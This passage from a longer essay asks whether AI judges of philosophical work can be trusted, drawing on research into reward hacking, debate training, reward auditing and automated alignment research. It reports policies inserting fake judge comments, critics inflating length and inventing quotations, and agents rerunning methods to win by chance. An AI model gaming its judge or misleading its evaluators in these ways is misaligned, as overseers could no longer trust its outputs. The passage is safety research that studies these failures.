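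Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences. With the original set-up, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. With a newer model and the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two versions. They agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues defended the limits on information as realistic, because people checking a model's work are often short of time and context.

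The experiment illustrates what can happen when a judge lacks the information that would settle the question, but it doesn't show that ordinary training makes models misleading. Missing information may be a bigger problem for alignment than for philosophy, where most of what a judge needs is in the text. Whether a safety test gave a model real opportunities to deceive depends on facts about the model that may not appear anywhere in the report, so a judge who reads only the report is much like a reward model that wasn't given the story.

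### How long correction takes

If philosophers miss an error at first, they have several more chances to catch it. Rival schools have a strong incentive to attack an argument that its author's friends found obvious. Students grow up with different assumptions from their teachers, and some will build careers on challenging their teachers' assumptions. There is usually no deadline, so an objection raised forty years later still counts.

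Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. They worry that in alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake. This worry applies mainly to very capable systems. Researchers can still test their methods on weaker models, where the risk is low and misbehaviour is often easy to see.

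In the earlier example about reputation, readers had a 5% chance each year of exposing a flaw, so they had a 79% chance of finding it within thirty years. If a company decides after three months, the chance that readers have found the flaw by then is only 1.3%. To have a 90% chance of finding it in time, they would have to work about 180 times as fast.

One reply is that philosophy's slow correction isn't worth much, because philosophers have settled few of their big debates in centuries. If a safety assessment depends on one of those debates, another thirty years of journal articles might not have helped, and a company that decides in three months gives up less than it seems to.

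The reply has some force, but philosophers can correct an error without settling the debate. Drucker and Mahowald cite the literature on causation as a case where philosophers' definitions and counterexamples have improved over a long period, although philosophers still disagree about what causation is. One reader who is looking for the problem and has enough time can find the two meanings of "opportunity to deceive" without a complete theory of trust.

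Unsettled debates also warn people not to rely too heavily on one argument. Nobody would risk a company on a proof that people have free will, because so many philosophers would reject it. Model judges may disagree less than they should. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that the errors of ten judge models were so correlated that the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. If all ten approved the argument about the safety test, a company could easily mistake their agreement for the kind of consensus that philosophers almost never reach.

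## What can AI developers correct that a profession cannot?

A developer whose policy has learned to exploit its judge can stop training, restore last week's copy of the policy, and restart with a better judge. Philosophers couldn't restart their field from 1980 if they decided it had gone wrong then. Philosophy's history may therefore make the risk in AI training look larger than it is.

### Stopping, restoring and retraining

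Developers already have a fairly standard routine for correcting a policy that learns to fool its judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for engineers, recommends regularly comparing the policy's outputs with the starting model's. If the judge's scores keep rising for 200 steps but the policy's win rate in these comparisons does not, the handbook advises developers to stop training and return to the last copy saved before the problem began. They should then double the penalty for moving away from the starting model and add the outputs that fooled the judge to the judge's training data as examples of bad work. The handbook also recommends collecting new ratings of the policy's outputs every 2,000 steps and retraining the judge on them, even if nothing seems wrong.

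The decline that Gao and colleagues measured happened partly because policies started writing answers unlike those in the judge's training data. Retraining the judge helps with this cause, but only if it happens soon enough and the people giving the new ratings aren't fooled by the same outputs. Liu and colleagues' policies found their winning strategy within about 1,000 steps, so retraining the judge every 2,000 steps would have been too late, at least if the steps were of similar size.

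Developers can also look for a judge's weaknesses before a policy exploits them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes reward models that researchers trained to resist texts designed to fool them. Policies trained against these models stayed closer to the starting model, and a language model rated their answers higher. The reward model trained most heavily in this way did worse than the ordinary one on standard test data but still produced better policies, which is more evidence that a fixed test is a poor guide to how a judge performs in training.

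In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to find outputs that a reward model overrated and a second to recognise such outputs from the reward model's internal activity. They then trained a policy, reducing its reward whenever the second model flagged an output. A detector trained on one kind of task helped suppress exploits in other kinds.

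Philosophy editors can't do much of this. A journal that regularly tested its referees with disguised papers, as Peters and Ceci did once, would soon lose them. A referee who realises that a slick paper fooled her may read the next one more carefully, but the thousands of other referees won't learn from her mistake.

Professions can still improve their incentives when somebody finds the right rule. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, gave the example of Registered Reports, in which a journal accepts or rejects a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Researchers then gain nothing by making the results look more exciting. Shulman said perhaps half of the findings in prestigious scientific journals hold up when others repeat the study, while Registered Reports hold up about as often as their statistics imply. Philosophy journals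 can't copy this rule, because a referee can't judge a philosophical argument without seeing it.

A developer can also choose which questions the model works on, whereas a university can't tell a tenured metaphysician to spend next year on safety cases. If the developer chooses well, this removes a large part of the problem that career incentives create for philosophy.

### Checking with a separate panel

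Restoring an earlier copy helps only if the developer knows which copy was still good. The handbook's warning signs include answers that keep getting longer, less varied wording, and a KL divergence above 15. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) offers another automatic diagnostic for deciding when to stop training. These signs could catch a policy that pads its answers, but they could miss an argument that equivocates on "opportunity to deceive", which needn't be long or unusual.

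A developer could instead ask a separate panel of philosophers to rate critiques, and not train on their ratings. Suppose the panel rates 100 critiques from each of ten saved copies of the policy, and the developer keeps the copy with the highest average. At ten minutes per critique, this takes about 167 hours, so five philosophers could finish in a week. The policy cannot learn the panel's quirks during training because it never receives the panel's ratings.

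However, the panel's ratings are also a proxy, and choosing a copy by its ratings optimises for them. If ratings of individual critiques have a standard deviation of 0.3, each copy's average has a standard error of 0.03. Even if all ten copies are equally good, the highest average will be about 0.05 too high by chance. A second panel would correct that small error, but not one that philosophers share. If both panels overrate confident prose, both will tend to prefer the most confident copy.

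The problem gets worse if the developer keeps consulting the same panel. After fifty rounds of changing the training settings and asking the panel again, the developer will have found settings that suit that panel. Retraining the judge on the panel's ratings would be worse still, because training would then optimise the policy for those ratings directly. The developer could keep another group of philosophers in reserve, but if an unfavourable verdict from that group leads to another attempt, its ratings have also started to guide the developer's choices.

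### Google DeepMind's debate experiment

Developers can also help the judge during training. In debate training, one model answers a question and another argues against the answer before the judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students. Because the problems have known answers, the researchers could check whether the model being trained was really improving.

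The policy was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The fixed judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues wanted the policy to surpass the judge because developers may one day have to use weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge gave eight verdicts on whether its final answer was right. The reward, r, was the share of verdicts in the solution's favour. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge decided. The solver's reward was still r, and the critic's was 1 − r. Kenton and colleagues also trained a policy with the known answers as its reward, to estimate how well it could do if the judge made no mistakes.

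| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on problems kept out of training | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge who also reads a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate reached 74.7%, compared with 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% with the known answers, so it closed 45% of the gap. The gain of about two percentage points is modest, and Kenton and colleagues care more that it lasted. But debate also used a learning rate a quarter as large and spent only about half of each batch on the solver, so the gain may have lasted partly because the policy changed more slowly. Slower training wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak, though.

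Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments into its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Under debate, the solver didn't learn to insert such comments, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

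The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy collapsed when critiques had no length limit. The team fixed this by penalising critiques longer than a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Even then, the critic used bold type and capital letters and claimed to have found a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because it was rewarded for winning.

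When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by not letting it reason before giving a verdict, the critic started inventing quotations. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge. Other ideas worked less well. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions made the reward hacking start sooner, and requiring solutions in short numbered steps led to a lower peak and a steeper decline. Critics that didn't learn along with the solver were no better than no critic.

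### Would debate work for philosophy?

The experiment's critic resembles the dozen people in Dennett's story who attack an eminent philosopher's overstatement, in that both have a reason to make easy objections. The philosophy profession publishes such objections and hires the people who wrote them, whereas Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the solver's first answer once training is over. They therefore don't mind if the critic nitpicks or even lies, as long as it pushes the solver to write better answers.

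The judge could solve two thirds of the mathematics problems itself, so it could often recognise a wrong answer independently. No judge can check an objection to utilitarianism that way, and Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive arguments may be much harder to distinguish from sound ones in subjective areas.

Debate might be easier in philosophy in one respect, however. The experiment's judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, so even after spotting a flaw in the reasoning, it might have had to solve the problem itself. A philosophy judge could decide only whether the critic had found a real flaw, which is close to what LMCA's raters do.

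The word limit would matter more in philosophy. A critic could easily explain the two meanings of "opportunity to deceive" in under 150 words, but would find it harder to show that a word changes meaning partway through a long safety case and that the conclusion depends on the change. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can keep a critic from explaining subtle errors.

Philosophical data are also scarce, which may favour reward hacking. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy's ability to get high scores from the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical ability did. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. A policy trained on LMCA could likewise learn more about how to exploit the judge's errors than about philosophy.

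Philosophy also has no known answers to measure accuracy against, so a developer can't tell when accuracy peaks. Kenton and colleagues think this makes debate especially useful, because a developer who can't find the peak needs a method that stays near it. But they needed known answers to find out that debate stayed near the peak. A developer training a policy on philosophy would have to hope that debate did the same there. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. But Liu and colleagues also checked their policies with a stronger judge, and the policies fooled it.

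### A ladder of judges

Some people hope that AI itself will provide better judges of philosophy. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder" in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for the research organisation Forethought. Philosophers first rate how well models reason, whether or not they agree with the models' conclusions. Developers use the ratings to produce models somewhat better at philosophy than the philosophers, and those models then rate the next generation. If each generation can recognise work a little better than its own, the process could eventually produce models far better at philosophy than humans. Developers could also use several different models as judges and trust the conclusions their successors agree on.

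The ladder resembles how academic standards spread, since people whose papers pleased referees later become referees. If philosophers overrate confident prose, the first models will learn to write it and may then reward it in their successors. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of passing on good standards. If no later generation notices and corrects a mistake, the chance that those standards survive ten generations is about 60%.

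Unlike philosophy departments, developers could keep every earlier generation of the judge, test each new one on arguments that philosophers have already rated carefully, and go back to generation four if generation five fails. These tests would become less useful as the models improve, though, because philosophers can rate only arguments they understand.

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't promise that the ladder will work. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree, in which case better reasoning alone wouldn't settle which of them is right. Even if different models' successors agreed, they might agree only because the models share errors.

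### Is good philosophy easier to recognise than to produce?

Bentham's Bulldog thinks good philosophy is generally easier to recognize than to produce, and gives the example of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Many people can see that Parfit's work is very good, though few could have written it. A commenter on Forethought's site replied that the general claim wasn't at all obvious.

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, also had doubts about philosophy when he defended the company's plan to automate alignment research in December 2022. In the comments under *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, Wei Dai asked him how the plan would deal with philosophical problems. Leike said he was less optimistic about these than about technical research, because philosophy is often much harder to evaluate and he wasn't sure that evaluating it is always easier than producing it.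 He could easily imagine an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that was persuasive and very difficult to refute, but found it harder to imagine claims about mathematics or data that were both persuasive and hard to disprove.

Leike doubted that people would need to solve many new philosophical problems to prevent the most serious risks. He thought they could postpone some questions, such as which beings matter morally. Dai answered that having to solve even a few could be a big problem, and that people or AIs would soon make persuasive arguments for AI rights, so people might not be able to postpone the question of which beings matter morally.

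Dai's larger worry was that AI could change the course of philosophy for the worse. He thought people often accept bad philosophical ideas but somehow make progress together over the long run, and that AI might disrupt whatever makes that possible. He suggested training models simultaneously on every kind of reasoning that alignment research needs, so that developers would find out early if philosophy was lagging. In 2026, Forethought interviewed him about whether people need to understand how philosophy works before they can trust AI to do it, which is still an open question.

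The Parfit example shows that people can recognise good work, but the ladder also requires judges to reject bad work that looks good. A judge who can do the first may still be bad at the second, and Claude Opus 4.5 was far too generous a judge in the counterexample game. The Parfit example also doesn't show whether people could reject bad philosophy after half a million rounds of training to make it look like Parfit's, because nobody has done that training.

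A good critic could make bad work easier to reject, but Kenton and colleagues found that such a critic is also hard to train. When they rewarded a critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this reasonably well. But it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the weaker judge to reach the correct verdict. A model on a ladder might similarly be able to identify a bad argument but unable to convince the judge that it is bad.

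### Borrowing methods from questions with answers

Shulman's plan relies much less on philosophers' ratings. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he proposed writing rules of reasoning in plain language and training models to follow them. One rule might be to ask whether you would accept the same argument if it favoured the other political party. Researchers would test which rules lead to correct answers on questions with known answers. They would keep the set small and simple, because a huge rulebook could just contain the answers.

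Next, researchers would train an AI to deceive people while still obeying the rules, to test whether the rules prevent deception. If they do, people would apply them to philosophy. Before that, Shulman also suggested testing the rules on harder questions, such as whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1900 could have anticipated quantum mechanics.

Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan and describes a version with several superintelligent AIs that reason differently. One might give more weight to intuitions and another to simplicity. Developers would find out which AI does best in fields such as mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask it about philosophy.

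A profession couldn't try this, because nobody can raise a hundred philosophers on different rules of reasoning and hire those who best predict things like wheat harvests. The plan also leaves less room for reward hacking, because researchers would use questions with known answers to choose which rules to keep. They would still have to make sure that the models couldn't find those answers in their training data.

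The difficulty comes when people apply the surviving rules to philosophy. Suppose one AI trusts the intuition that torturing people for fun is wrong, and another ignores all moral intuitions. They may predict the results of physics experiments equally well, in which case the developer can't use those tests to choose between them. The wrong one could even score higher. People's intuitions about physics are often wrong, so an AI that distrusts intuitions may do better at physics and then carry the same distrust into ethics, where intuitions may be most of the evidence.

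Bentham's Bulldog acknowledged that good reasoning may not be enough without the right starting intuitions, but thought it was hard to see how people could get closer to assurance. A commenter replied that people could think carefully about how philosophy differs from science and adjust for the differences. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that developers should also test the AIs on philosophical cases where people are confident of the answer. The commenter pointed out that someone would still have to decide which answers count as right. Developers would then be using philosophers' judgments as a proxy again, though only for the clearest cases.

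The tests that most resemble philosophy are also scarce. Shulman notes that major historical developments aren't independent. Training an AI on what happened in quantum mechanics, for example, gives it a strong hint about whether nuclear weapons exist. Developers could create millions of test questions about arithmetic, but very few about how scientists revised their basic picture of the world.

### Automated research with measurable goals

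Corrections work much better when developers can measure what they want. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy. They described the work in a report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), and in a paper with a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

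For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour, and shared the results. Three to five public benchmarks measured progress. The agents' overall score was a geometric mean, so it fell to zero if any benchmark failed to improve. Chen and colleagues also hid another benchmark from the agents and ran separate audits in which another model tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

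The leading methods improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems, and the gains carried over to larger models. When the agents used only one benchmark to measure progress, their methods didn't generalise, so the variety of tests mattered. A developer training AI on philosophy would need several measures of good argument that don't share the same errors, and different groups of philosophers may not provide such measures.

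Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was not quite fair, because the people had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from the human ideas didn't improve their results.

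Bowkis and colleagues worry about research where people have to judge the work and may miss its errors. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues chose problems with benchmarks for these agents, and they warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Somebody had already done the conceptual work of deciding what counts as deception and how to test for it.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Philosophers do much the same when they send a rejected paper unchanged to another journal, and nobody considers it cheating. Chen and colleagues could tell that a higher score was luck because they knew the method hadn't changed, whereas the next journal's editors usually don't know that the paper has been rejected.

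The agents' methods still weakened the models in ways that the checks allowed. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, but their tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods made the models worse at following detailed instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The researchers know about this loss because they had a test for following instructions, but a developer who trains a model to write philosophy has no comparable test for whether its arguments have become shallower.
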